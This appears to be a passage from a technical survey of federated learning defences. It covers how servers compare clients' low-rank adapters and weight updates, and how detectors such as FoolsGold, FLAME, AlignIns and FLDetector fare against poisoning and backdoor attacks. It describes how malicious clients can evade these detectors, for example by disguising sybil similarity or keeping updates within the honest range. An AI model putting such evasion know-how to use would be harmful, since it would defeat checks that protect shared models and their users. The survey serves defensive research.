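The last term is tiny when both changes are small. The first two depend on the shared starting weights, so similar factor changes produce similar product changes. In the first round B is zero, which leaves mainly δB · A, so comparing B matrices should work well.

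Plain gradient descent also limits rescaling. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that BᵀB − AAᵀ stays constant if both factors have the same learning rate and the training steps are infinitely small. This quantity is 0 when B and A are both 1, but 99.99 when B is 10 and A is 0.1, so training under these conditions could not turn one pair into the other. Finite steps make the quantity drift, and the result does not cover Adam, a common optimiser for adapters.

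For whole networks, researchers check whether two sets of weights are compatible by measuring the error along the straight line between them:

(1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

If the error stays low all the way, the networks have linear mode connectivity. The two equivalent networks in the first example lack it, because the network midway between them outputs zero. *Algorithms for Collaborative Machine Learning under Statistical Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that independently trained networks typically lack it too. Its own method relies on straight-line connections between local and federated models, which are trained together from the start. Similarly, averaging McMahan and colleagues' digit networks worked only when they had the same starting values.

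Starting from the same weights does not guarantee that neurons keep the same roles across clients. In *Fed²*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021) examined one layer across ten clients that were training an image classifier by federated averaging. They identified the class each neuron responded to most strongly, and this class often differed between clients for neurons in the same position. The measure is coarse, because a small change in weights can switch the top class of a neuron that responds almost equally to two classes. The result is still a reason to check for misalignment during federated training.

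Two adapter experiments suggest that longer local training makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues trained three clients for ten steps per round, and their method, which R does not affect, beat plain averaging of factors by about 0.9 percentage points. *FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 20 local epochs, or passes through the data, and aligned the factors before averaging. It beat plain averaging by 2.2 points with three clients, 4.6 with ten and 10.5 with 50.

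The experiments used different models, ranks and methods, so the length of training may not explain the whole gap. They also measured the accuracy of the combined model, not how often a detector would flag the wrong client.

Different starting weights are a more serious problem. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on one task from five random starts, and on four different tasks from the same start. Runs from the same start learned similar A matrices even when the tasks differed, while runs on the same task learned similar B matrices. A detector that compared A matrices could therefore group clients by their starting weights.

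Clients with adapters of different ranks have factor lists of different lengths. Padding the shorter list with zeros makes subtraction possible, but the result still depends on the order and signs of the rank directions. Personal adapters that stay on a device for months are also difficult to compare, because no shared reset limits how much their factors can change.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which clients applied random rotations to their factors before averaging. Each client's own adapter worked exactly as before, but the combined model's accuracy on MNLI fell to 31.8%, about what guessing would achieve on a task with three possible answers.

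### Comparing products

The table lists alternatives to comparing raw weights. Each adapter changes a d × k matrix and has rank r, a hidden layer has h neurons, and m is the number of test inputs. The amount of computation is given as an approximate number of multiplications, except in the last row.

| What the server compares | What it ignores | Cost for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Products BA | any invertible R | (d + k)r² |
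| Subspaces of B | any invertible R, plus scale and sign | dr² |
| Factors after rotation | rotations and reflections | (d + k)r² + r³ |
| Neurons after matching | the order of neurons | h³ per layer |
| B matrices with one fixed A | nothing, since B is unique | dr |
| Outputs on probe inputs | any change that preserves those outputs | m runs of each model |

For adapters, the distance between products is the natural default. Its square is

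‖B₁A₁ − B₂A₂‖² = ‖B₁A₁‖² + ‖B₂A₂‖² − 2⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For matrices X and Y, that sum equals trace(YᵀX), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Putting in the products gives trace(A₂ᵀB₂ᵀB₁A₁). A trace doesn't change when the first matrix moves to the end, so

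⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace((B₂ᵀB₁)(A₁A₂ᵀ))

Both brackets are small r × r matrices, and the server never has to build the full products. If the first client uses B₁R and R⁻¹A₁ instead, R and R⁻¹ are adjacent in the product and cancel. Pairing an adapter with itself in the same formula gives its length.

For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, the trace takes about 98,000 multiplications, while building one full product takes 4.7 million. The formula also works for clients with different ranks, as long as the server includes the scaling constant that LoRA applies to each product. If a model has many adapted matrices, the server adds their squared distances.

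This is enough for Krum, cosine similarity and many clustering methods, which need only distances or angles between pairs. The coordinate-wise median still needs the full entries.

Some detectors compare each client with a central model instead. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) builds one such model by averaging the clients' products and keeping the r strongest directions, which gives the rank-r matrix with the smallest mean squared distance to the clients. Attackers can pull this average towards their own updates, so it isn't a safe reference without robust filtering first.

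### Comparing subspaces

Another approach compares the directions in which adapters can change a layer's output. These directions form the column space of B, which the server can represent by the matrix

P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

This matrix projects any vector onto the column space. Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, give a short proof that P ignores the choice of factors. Replacing B with BR gives

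BR(RᵀBᵀBR)⁻¹RᵀBᵀ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

To compare two clients with little computation, the server finds a matrix U for each client. The columns of U are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of B. The squared distance between the projections is then r₁ + r₂ − 2‖U₁ᵀU₂‖².

In the rank-one example, this distance is correctly zero for the flipped copy, but it is also zero for the reversed adapter and would be zero for an adapter 100 times as strong. The measure also ignores A, so it can't show which inputs trigger the change. It is less suited to checking whether an update is harmful than to grouping clients by task, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that B follows the task.

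Chen and colleagues recover the missing sign and strength with a second step. They average the clients' projections, take the strongest shared directions U_ref, and describe each update in those directions:

Zᵢ = U_refᵀBᵢAᵢ

In the rank-one example, with U_ref = (1, 0)ᵀ, the original adapter gives (1, 0) and the reversed one gives (−1, 0). Clients can now be compared with ordinary distances.

However, Zᵢ omits any part of an update that lies outside the shared directions. This may be acceptable for training, but an unusual client's most distinctive behaviour could be in the part the server discards. A detector should therefore also record the squared norm of the discarded part, ‖BᵢAᵢ‖² − ‖Zᵢ‖². Nothing is discarded if the number of directions the server keeps is at least the sum of the clients' ranks.

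Another weakness is that the projections used to choose the shared directions ignore the strength of an update, so a client with a tiny update has as much influence on that choice as an equally weighted client with a large one. Chen and colleagues mention weighting by strength as future work.

### Aligning factors and neurons

Instead of avoiding the factors, a server can rotate each client's factors to match a reference. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the rotation or reflection R that minimises

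‖RᵀA − A_ref‖²

The best R is VUᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition A_refAᵀ = UΣVᵀ. The aligned factors are then BR and RᵀA. For the flipped copy in the rank-one example, R = −1, which restores the original signs.

Zhang and colleagues allow rotations but exclude reflections. At rank one, the only rotation is R = 1, so their version would leave the flipped copy unchanged. A detector should therefore allow reflections too. It should also compare both factors after alignment, because for the reversed adapter, R = −1 makes A match perfectly and moves the whole difference into B.

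Averaging factors separately introduces an error, because the product of the average factors differs from the average of the products. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on five language tasks, alignment made this error 9 to 27 times smaller. On the two tasks where they tested different rotation strengths, partial rotation gave the best accuracy and full rotation made it worse. They suggest that the reference is unreliable early in training. A detector that aligns to a poor reference could have the same problem.

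Rotation can't undo a change of scale. For example, B = 10 and A = 0.1 have the same product as B = 1 and A = 1, but no rotation turns one pair into the other. Kim's balancing step fixes this case by multiplying B by c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖) and dividing A by c. Here c is 0.1, so both factors become 1.

Alignment is useful only if the server works with the factors themselves. *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) proves that rotating both factors leaves their product unchanged, so a server that already compares products gains nothing from alignment.

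For ordinary layers, the server has to match neurons instead. Peng and colleagues describe a common method, which runs the same inputs through two networks and finds the order P that minimises

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − P yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two layers' responses to input i. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items with the least total mismatch, finds the best match for a layer. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) gives some theoretical support for this approach by deriving a tighter bound on the error along the line between two networks after alignment.

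*Git Re-Basin* (2022) matches the weights themselves, so it needs no training data, which helps in federated learning. Its method ran in seconds and removed the rise in error between some independently trained networks, whereas an earlier search method took days and reduced it only modestly. Such results support the conjecture, described in *Deep Model Merging* (2024), that all good solutions are connected once their neurons are in the right order. The survey also covers FedMA, a federated method that uses the Hungarian algorithm to match clients' layers before averaging them.

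When clients have different data, though, some neurons may have no match. This can happen if one client learns about cats and another about lorries, and Yu and colleagues warn that forcing a match can severely damage the combined model. They also note that two sets of weights can be close without representing the same feature. Matching can also bias detection, because the algorithm minimises the distance between two clients and so can make them seem more alike than they are.

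### Fixing one factor for everyone

The server can avoid most of these problems by giving every client the same A and letting them train only B. If A has full rank, each product then has only one possible B. If the rows of A are also perpendicular and have length 1,

‖B₁A − B₂A‖ = ‖B₁ − B₂‖

The ordinary distance between B matrices now equals the distance between products. Clients also upload half as many numbers when the original matrix is square. If clients instead keep one factor private, the server can't calculate the products.

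Fixing A makes the adapter less flexible, because it can respond only to the input features that A selects. Zhu and colleagues argue that a random A often selects enough of them. They proved for linear regression that training B with a random fixed A is very likely to work at least as well as training A with a random fixed B, when the rank is small compared with the layer's dimensions.

The federated results are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with three clients, fixing A gave an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 87.1% for training and averaging both factors. With 50 clients, fixing A was slightly better, at 77.2% against 76.8%.

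A related method for whole networks keeps some weights fixed as anchors during training, so that neurons have less freedom to change places. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) tested this in federated learning, among other settings.

### Gradients have the same problem

If a client takes one ordinary gradient step per round, its update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. Any problem with the size of gradients therefore also affects detectors that use the size of updates.

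Kim tested this by rewriting trained models in equivalent forms, checking that their predictions stayed the same, and recalculating the gradients. Most of the tests used attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which words influence one another. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c makes the query gradient c times smaller and the key gradient c times larger.

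In 66 tests on language classifiers, Kim ranked the heads by gradient size before and after rescaling. In the median test, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. Kim also looked at clipping, which limits the length of each example's gradient. Rescaling changed whether the limit applied for a median of 20.8% of examples, and for as many as half.

Removing the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier left one version 50.92% accurate and the other 94.84%. The lists of removed heads differed in four heads.

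Kim also proved that rescaling can produce any ranking at all. For factors A and B with squared gradient lengths a and b, the combined squared length after rescaling by c is

ac² + b/c²

This grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. If each component has its own c, suitable choices can put the components in any order.

These changes were deliberate, and ordinary models are less extreme. Balancing the paired matrices in eight public models required scales of only 0.837 to 1.077. Comparisons within a round are safer than comparisons over time, because clients that start a round from the same weights also start with the same scales. If the server splits the average product into new factors between rounds, a client's factor gradients can jump even though its data haven't changed.

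Balancing the matrices before measuring gradients restored the same top three heads in all 66 tests. Multiplying the length of each gradient by the length of its weights also restored them, because the two changes of scale cancel. For adapters, Kim derives a score that stays the same under any invertible R. It measures the gradient of the product, limited to changes that a rank-r adapter can make, and requires inverting only small r × r matrices. But B must have full rank, so the score can't be used at the usual starting point, where B is zero.

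*A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (Takeda, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to training. It treats each set of equivalent factor pairs as a single point and measures small steps between these points, using about (d + k)r² operations. This kind of measure could also suit a detector that checks small updates to a shared starting model.

An invariant measurement is consistent but not necessarily useful. In Kim's tests, choosing heads for removal by their balanced gradients always gave the same heads, but removing them could still harm the model.

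### From weights to behaviour

Even the distance between products can be a poor guide to what a model does, because it gives every input direction equal importance. Let D = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂ be the difference between two adapters. For an input x to the layer, the outputs differ by Dx, and the mean squared difference is

E‖Dx‖² = trace(DΣDᵀ), where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

Suppose inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean squares of 100 and 0.01. If two adapters differ by 1 in the weight on the first coordinate, their outputs differ by a mean square of 100. Another pair that differs by 10 in the weight on the second coordinate is ten times further apart in weight space, but its outputs differ by a mean square of only 1.

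A server with representative inputs can correct for this by replacing A₁A₂ᵀ in the trace formula with A₁ΣA₂ᵀ. This gives the right distance for that layer, but later layers may still amplify or cancel the difference.

Adapters on different layers can cancel each other's effects completely. Swapping two neurons changes the incoming and outgoing weight matrices by a rank-one matrix each, so two rank-one adapters could swap the neurons in the first example. Both adapters would have non-zero products, but the network would behave exactly as before. Training is unlikely to produce a perfect swap by chance, but comparing products still removes only the ambiguity within each adapter.

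Adapters with equal products can also behave identically now and differently after more training. If G is the gradient with respect to the product, *Rethinking Factor Sharing in Federated LoRA* gives the effect of one training step with learning rate η:

change in BA = −η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA) + η²GAᵀBᵀG

The first term depends on the individual factors. Suppose G is zero except for an entry g in the top left corner. If we ignore the small η² term, factors of 1 and 1 move the product by −2ηg, while factors of 10 and 0.1 move it by about −100ηg. Cesista and colleagues note that training often diverges this way once the factors' scales drift apart. An operator who tracks personal adapters should therefore record the balance between the factors as well as their product.

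The most direct alternative is to run both models on the same probe inputs and compare their outputs:

(1/m) Σⱼ ‖f₁(xⱼ) − f₂(xⱼ)‖²

This works for any pair of models that produce comparable outputs, whatever their weights, ranks or architectures. It needs a small tolerance for rounding errors. In one of Kim's tests, two mathematically identical versions of GPT-2-large chose different next words 0.05% of the time. If language models sample their answers, the comparison must be statistical and use repeated runs.

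Running the models also takes much more compute than comparing adapters. With 50 clients and 200 probes, the server needs 10,000 model runs per round. The server must have access to each complete model. If part of a model stays on the client, the client must run the probes, and a malicious client could report false answers.

The main weakness of comparing outputs is that it misses any behaviour the probes don't trigger. Two models can agree on all 200 inputs while one contains a backdoor that responds to a phrase absent from those inputs. The weights might still contain evidence of that backdoor, so a server with the resources to compare both outputs and weights has good reason to do so.

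## Experiments that compare clients within one round

A detector that uses only the current round's updates, without past behaviour or trusted data, has to compare them with each other. Most of the experiments below tested backdoors in image classifiers. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the final model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A low rate shows that the defence as a whole worked, but not that the detector flagged the right clients, because a later step may have stopped the attack.

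### Too different or too similar

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed FoolsGold, a method that reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. One attacker may control several clients, or sybils, which all push the model towards the same goal. Their updates may then be more alike than those of honest clients with different data. Distance-based filters such as Krum instead favour updates that lie close to others and reject the outliers.

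Suppose five clients each send an update of length 1. The table gives the cosine similarity of each pair of updates, followed by each client's Krum score (lower is better, allowing for one bad client) and FoolsGold weight.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Krum score | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
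| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| E | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 4.4 | 1 |

The squared distance between two updates of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so A and B, which are very close, score well. FoolsGold starts each client's weight at 1 minus that client's highest similarity to any other client. It softens the penalty for a client that merely resembles a more suspicious one, then rescales the weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

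The similarities among A, B and E are the same whether A and B are sybils and E is an honest hospital with rare patients, or A and B are honest hospitals in the same city and E is a lone attacker. In the first case, a distance filter that drops the worst score removes E and keeps both sybils. In the second, FoolsGold removes the two honest hospitals and gives the attacker full weight.

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) combines the two assumptions in one score. The first part is higher when a client's update is closer to the others, not counting its nearest and farthest neighbours. The second part is the spread of the group of updates closest to the client's, divided by the length of that group's average update, so a suspiciously uniform group lowers the score. The server multiplies the two parts and drops the f clients with the lowest scores, where f is the assumed number of attackers.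 In tests with 10 to 100 clients, 10–30% of them malicious, *PRODIGY* kept models usable in some settings with uneven data where other rules failed.

But a combined score still has to favour one explanation. For the five clients above with f = 2, A and B score 0.11, C and D 0.52, and E 0.50. PRODIGY would therefore remove A and B, the similar pair, as FoolsGold does, and keep E at nearly full weight.

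### FoolsGold's early and later results

Fung and colleagues' basic test used ten honest clients, each holding images of a single handwritten digit. With plain averaging, two sybils with mislabelled data were enough to make the final model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold kept the attack success rate of five sybils below 1% on digits and faces, whether or not the clients' data overlapped. It also withstood 990 sybils against ten honest clients. The full method compares clients' accumulated updates, but the main tests switched this memory off and compared only updates from the current round.

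MultiKrum did badly in the same setting, even though the server knew the number of sybils. Honest clients held different digits, so their updates varied more than the sybils' updates did, and MultiKrum removed honest clients. It failed once sybils exceeded about a third of all clients.

FoolsGold was weak against a single attacker, which had no other attacker to resemble. In one test on network-traffic data, it also penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommended combining FoolsGold with a method such as MultiKrum, and the combination stopped a simultaneous attack by five sybils and one independent attacker.

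Later tests of FoolsGold have been much less favourable. In *FedDLAD*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2025) ran it with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Three backdoor attacks succeeded 80–85% of the time, even though all clients had a similar mix of classes. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) found that FoolsGold reduced one attack's success rate to about 3% but left two others at 51–69%. When only 20 of 100 clients took part in each round, the attack Xu and colleagues tested succeeded almost every time.

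This is probably partly because the early attacks were easier to detect. Fung and colleagues used mostly one-layer models, and compared only the final layer when they tested neural networks. When an attacker trains a deeper network on both ordinary and triggered images, its update also reflects normal learning, which can hide its similarity to other attackers' updates. The later results come from researchers presenting competing methods, but several groups found the same weakness.

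### Clustering by direction

*FLAME* (2021) clusters clients by the direction of their models, clips the length of the updates it keeps, and adds noise to weaken any remaining malicious influence. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, links clients through their shortest distances and looks for dense groups. FLAME sets the minimum group size to N/2 + 1 for N clients, keeps the majority group, and rejects the rest as outliers. In a round of 20 clients, the group must contain at least 11, so the server can reject at most nine.

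This rule lets the server keep every client when nobody attacks. K-means, a simpler method, divides the clients into however many groups the operator requests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that forcing two groups can discard honest clients in a round without an attack. Trusting the larger group also fails when attackers outnumber honest clients. Their method clusters by density and uses a few clients known to be honest to identify the honest group, so it needs information beyond the updates themselves.

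Attackers can dominate a round even when they are a minority overall. If six of 20 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, attackers make up at least half of the group in about 7% of rounds. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) therefore had every client take part in every round when they compared eight single-round schemes in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*. All eight still did much worse when clients' data differed, and some failed even without attackers.

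FLAME also depends on clients having similar data. In Ding and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of three attacks from 76–87% to below 1% when clients had similar data. They then made the data uneven by using a Dirichlet distribution to give clients random shares of each class, with smaller values of its parameter α producing greater differences between clients. At α = 0.5, attack success under FLAME was 23% on handwritten digits, 44% on clothing images, 75% on house numbers and 78% on CIFAR-10.

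With the milder setting of α = 1, attack success fell to 16% on CIFAR-10, as expected, but rose to 99% on handwritten digits. The degree of unevenness alone therefore can't explain the results. An operator would have to test FLAME on data resembling their own, because its performance on one dataset is weak evidence of its performance on another.

### Looking at fewer coordinates

A detector can sometimes find a weak signal by measuring only a small part of the model. In the earlier theoretical example, a backdoor spread over 10,000 of a million weights increased an update's distance from the honest mean by only about 0.1%. If the server measured the distance over only those 10,000 weights, the increase would be 12%.

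The effect on similarity is larger still. If two attackers share this backdoor but have independent noise, the cosine between their deviations from the honest mean is about 0.0025 over the whole model and 0.2 over the affected weights. But the server doesn't know which weights are affected.

Fung and colleagues chose which features FoolsGold should compare by their importance in the model's output layer. They tested this against sybils that disguised their similarity by adding differences in irrelevant features, such as the black borders of digit images. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all features and failed when it compared fewer than about 10% of them. But at 1%, the model's accuracy began to fall, because honest clients also looked alike on so few features.

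AlignIns, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, uses the largest entries in each client's update. It combines two measurements:

- the cosine between the update and the weights of the current shared model
- the share of the update's largest 30% of entries whose signs match the majority of clients

For a model with ten weights, the second measurement would cover three entries, and an update with two matching signs would score 0.67. For each measurement, the server subtracts the median score from each client's score and divides by the standard deviation. It rejects any client with either result above 1 or below −1, then clips the remaining updates to their median length.

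When clients held similar CIFAR-10 data and four of the 20 were malicious, AlignIns reduced the average success rate of three attacks to 2.2%, compared with 61.7% under plain averaging. A filter that removed exactly the malicious clients would have left 2.1%. On CIFAR-100, AlignIns reduced the average from 97.5% to 0.6%.

The threshold is strict, however. If scores followed a bell curve, about 32% of clients would fail each test, and about 53% would fail at least one if the tests were independent. In the experiment without an attack, accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.6%, but the filter may still have removed many honest clients, because a server can discard many updates without much loss when clients have similar data. Removing honest clients would do more harm if one of them had the only examples of a rare disease.

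In *STAR-FL*, Tabassum and Wu (2026) look only at the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class predictions. They argue that targeted attacks change this layer most, because the attacker has to connect the trigger to a class. They use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the last-layer updates vary most, then split the updates into two groups with k-means and treat the group with the higher average cosine similarity as malicious. Like FoolsGold, this method assumes that malicious updates resemble each other more than honest ones do, but it applies the assumption to groups.

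With 20 clients, two of them malicious, this single-round filter left attack success at 2.0% on clothing images and 4.6% on CIFAR-10. These figures are weaker evidence for the filter than they appear. Only half of the clients took part in each round, so both attackers would be present in about 24% of rounds, and when only one is present, there is no other malicious update for its update to resemble. The attackers also poisoned their data only every third round. A robust aggregation rule with no filter did about as well, at 1.3% and 4.7%.

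The full STAR-FL method also checks each client's history and applies that same aggregation rule. When the data were uneven, Tabassum and Wu let the number of groups vary and dropped an outlier test, to avoid excluding honest clients.

A detector that inspects only part of an update can miss harmful changes in the rest. A server that checks only the last layer can miss a backdoor in earlier layers, where a network learns to recognise the trigger. AlignIns applies its sign test to the largest entries of each client's own update, so the client being checked partly determines what the server examines. Harmful changes spread over many smaller entries would escape that test. An operator could run one detector on selected weights and another on the whole update, but each extra test adds false positives unless the operator loosens the thresholds.

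### What stops the attack after detection

Ding and colleagues tested the parts of FedDLAD separately, which makes it easier to see what detection contributes. The first layer computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models. It gives each client a connectivity-based outlier factor, which measures the length of the path through neighbouring points that connects that client to the rest. The server uses these scores to divide clients into trusted and untrusted groups.

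The second layer checks individual coordinates. If Q₁ and Q₃ are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted updates, the server accepts values between

Q₁ − μ(Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + μ(Q₃ − Q₁)

where μ controls how strict the test is. It reverses the sign of any value outside this range. A final step compares the untrusted updates with the trusted average and readmits the most similar ones.

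When clients had similar data, the outlier scores alone kept attack success at or below 0.5% on all three datasets in this test. When the data was uneven, the scores missed too many attackers, and attack success rose to 96% on clothing images, 86% on house numbers and 50% on CIFAR-10. Adding the coordinate check cut it to between 2% and 8%.

AlignIns shows the same pattern. With uneven data, attack success was 94% with only the sign test and 78% with only the cosine test. Using both tests reduced it to 47%, and also clipping the remaining updates reduced it to 1.7%. Clipping doesn't identify malicious clients, so the 1.7% result is much better evidence of protection than of detection.

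The table compares these results on CIFAR-10. The studies used different models, attacks and degrees of unevenness, so comparisons are safest within a row. The results for FoolsGold and FLAME come from Ding and colleagues' tests.

| Defence | Clients | Malicious | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 50 | 20% | 85.2% | 83.6% |
| FLAME | 50 | 20% | 0.9% | 78.3% |
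| FedDLAD, outlier scores only | 50 | 20% | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| FedDLAD, complete | 50 | 20% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| AlignIns, direction tests only | 20 | 20% | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| AlignIns, complete | 20 | 20% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| STAR-FL, complete | 20 | 30% | 4.1% | 13.0% |

STAR-FL's 13% also came with a large loss of accuracy on clean images. Its model classified 43% of them correctly when clients had uneven data, compared with 73% when they had similar data. Uneven data makes training harder even without an attack, so the defence may not have caused the whole loss.

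The second layer of FedDLAD also disadvantages unusual clients. Suppose five clients in the trusted group send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0 for one coordinate. With μ = 1.5, a common choice in statistics, the accepted range is 0.7 to 1.5, so the server changes 5.0 to −5.0. The average becomes −0.16, although every client sent a positive value. Ding and colleagues found that reversing outliers stopped attacks much better than setting them to zero or replacing them with the median. But if the client that sent 5.0 is honest, the server moves the model away from what that client has learned.

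### Weak noise and weak backdoors

Most of these experiments don't report how many honest and malicious updates the defence rejected. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) do so in *PoCQ*, for a system with no central server. They trained a classifier of colon-tissue images on uneven data across 20 nodes, four of them malicious. A committee of four to six other nodes checks each update in two ways. An update fails the first check if its length in at least two of the model's four weight matrices is below 0.1 or above 2.5 times the committee's median. It fails the second if its cosine with the median direction is below −0.1.

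Abed and colleagues varied the amount of random noise that malicious nodes added to each weight. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 77.59%.

| Noise per weight | Malicious updates excluded | Honest updates excluded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2% | 0.3% | 74.65% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.4% | 74.61% |
| 0.002 | 13% | 0.1% | 76.26% |
| 0.004 | 93% | 0.3% | 76.81% |
| 0.008 | 100% | 0.3% | 77.15% |

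The jump between 0.002 and 0.004 follows from the length test. Random noise of size σ in each of d weights has a length of about σ√d, and this length varies very little when d is large. If an honest update to one matrix has length h, the noisy version has length √(h² + σ²d). This exceeds the threshold of 2.5h once the noise is about 2.3 times as long as the honest update. Attackers with similar honest updates therefore cross the threshold at nearly the same noise level. The exclusion figures also count updates from nodes that were already suspended, so the high rates partly reflect suspensions from earlier rounds.

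Abed and colleagues conclude that noise below the threshold needs little defence because averaging absorbs it. Accuracy losses of 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points in the undetected range mostly support this. However, the two weakest attacks had the largest losses, so noise level alone can't explain the differences. Ordinary variation between training runs may account for some of them.

In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) detect poisoned updates by having the server compress and decompress each update and measure how much this changes it. They argue that a perturbation too weak to show up in these measurements is also less likely to do much damage. In 18 tests where nine of 25 clients were malicious and clients held similar data, their method had the best accuracy in seven and was within 1.7 percentage points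 of the best in the rest. The study covered only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors.

The reassurance depends on the noise being random. Independent noise largely cancels across clients and rounds, but small changes in a consistent direction add up, as in the earlier example of ten clients that send the same shift.

A backdoor resembles the consistent shift more than the noise, since its updates keep pushing the model towards the same hidden response. PoCQ's tests included no backdoors, but did include malicious updates designed to stay within the honest range. With uneven data, the system excluded between 0% and 7.5% of these. Where it excluded none, the malicious updates had an average cosine of 0.69 with the committee's median direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so the malicious ones looked more normal. With only four attackers, they reduced overall accuracy by at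 most 1.3 percentage points, but overall accuracy doesn't measure whether a backdoor works.

In the FedDLAD tests on clothing images with uneven data, when the server used only the outlier scores, the backdoor worked on 96.3% of triggered images and the model classified 87.0% of clean images correctly. Adding the coordinate check cut the backdoor's success to 1.8%, with clean accuracy at 86.7%. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the backdoor and judged the compromised model slightly better.

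## Experiments that use a client's history or a trusted reference

A client whose updates differ from those of other clients may still be behaving consistently with its own past. For example, a hospital with atypical patients should send unusual updates in every round, and these should change gradually as the shared model improves. The server can also train or test models on a few trusted examples, which gives it a reference that no client controls. Both approaches add information that a single round of updates lacks. However, the server can use a client's history only if it can recognise the client when it returns, and trusted examples help only if they resemble the clients' data.

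### Predicting a client's next update

*FLDetector* (2022) observes that a malicious client's updates are inconsistent from one round to the next. The server predicts each client's update and measures how far the actual update is from the prediction.

Let gᵢ(w) be client i's gradient at the shared model w. When the shared model moves from wₜ₋₁ to wₜ, the mean value theorem gives

gᵢ(wₜ) = gᵢ(wₜ₋₁) + Hᵢ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

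Hᵢ is the client's Hessian, a matrix that records how the gradient changes as each weight changes, averaged over the path between the two models. The server can't compute it without the client's data. It therefore uses one estimate, Ĥ, for everyone. A standard method called L-BFGS builds Ĥ from past changes in the shared model and in the combined update. The prediction is

ĝᵢ = gᵢ(wₜ₋₁) + Ĥ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

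The server divides each client's prediction error, ‖ĝᵢ − gᵢ‖, by the sum of all clients' errors, then averages the result over recent rounds to get a suspicion score. Next, it tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, k-means splits the clients into two groups, and the server removes the group with the higher average score.

In the earlier example with five clients and one weight, four clients have the gradient x and the fifth has x − 5. At x = 0 the average gradient is −1, so a step with learning rate 0.5 moves the model to 0.5. Every client's curvature is 1, so the server predicts gradients of 0.5 for the four and −4.5 for the fifth, which are exactly the values honest clients send. The fifth client therefore has no prediction error, although a distance filter would probably remove it. A malicious client that consistently sent the gradients such data would produce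 would also have no prediction error.

Using a single Hessian for all clients can also make an honest client look suspicious. Suppose the fifth client is honest but its gradient is 3x − 5, which changes faster than the others' gradients. The average curvature is now 1.4, so the server predicts gradients of 0.7 for the other four clients and −4.3 for the fifth. The real values are 0.5 and −3.5. When the server divides each client's error by the total error, the four clients score 0.125 each and the fifth scores 0.5, so the clustering step could easily remove the fifth.

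*FLDetector* reports accurate detection on three datasets, including against attacks designed to evade it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that *FLDetector* often failed when clients had different data. *FLDetector* also needs time to build up a history. Han, Buyukates and colleagues point out in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) that *FLDetector*'s published code starts detection at round 50 for two datasets of handwritten characters and at round 20 for CIFAR-10, which leaves earlier attacks unchecked.

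### Forecasts when attackers are the majority

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, designed a filter called FLANDERS for rounds in which malicious clients outnumber honest ones. It puts the clients' models side by side in a matrix Θₜ, with one column per client and one row per weight, and forecasts the next matrix from the last:

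Θₜ ≈ AΘₜ₋₁B

A describes how weights influence one another over time, and B describes how clients influence one another over time. The server fits both to recent rounds by least squares. Each client's anomaly score is the squared distance between its model and its forecast. The server keeps the k clients with the lowest scores.

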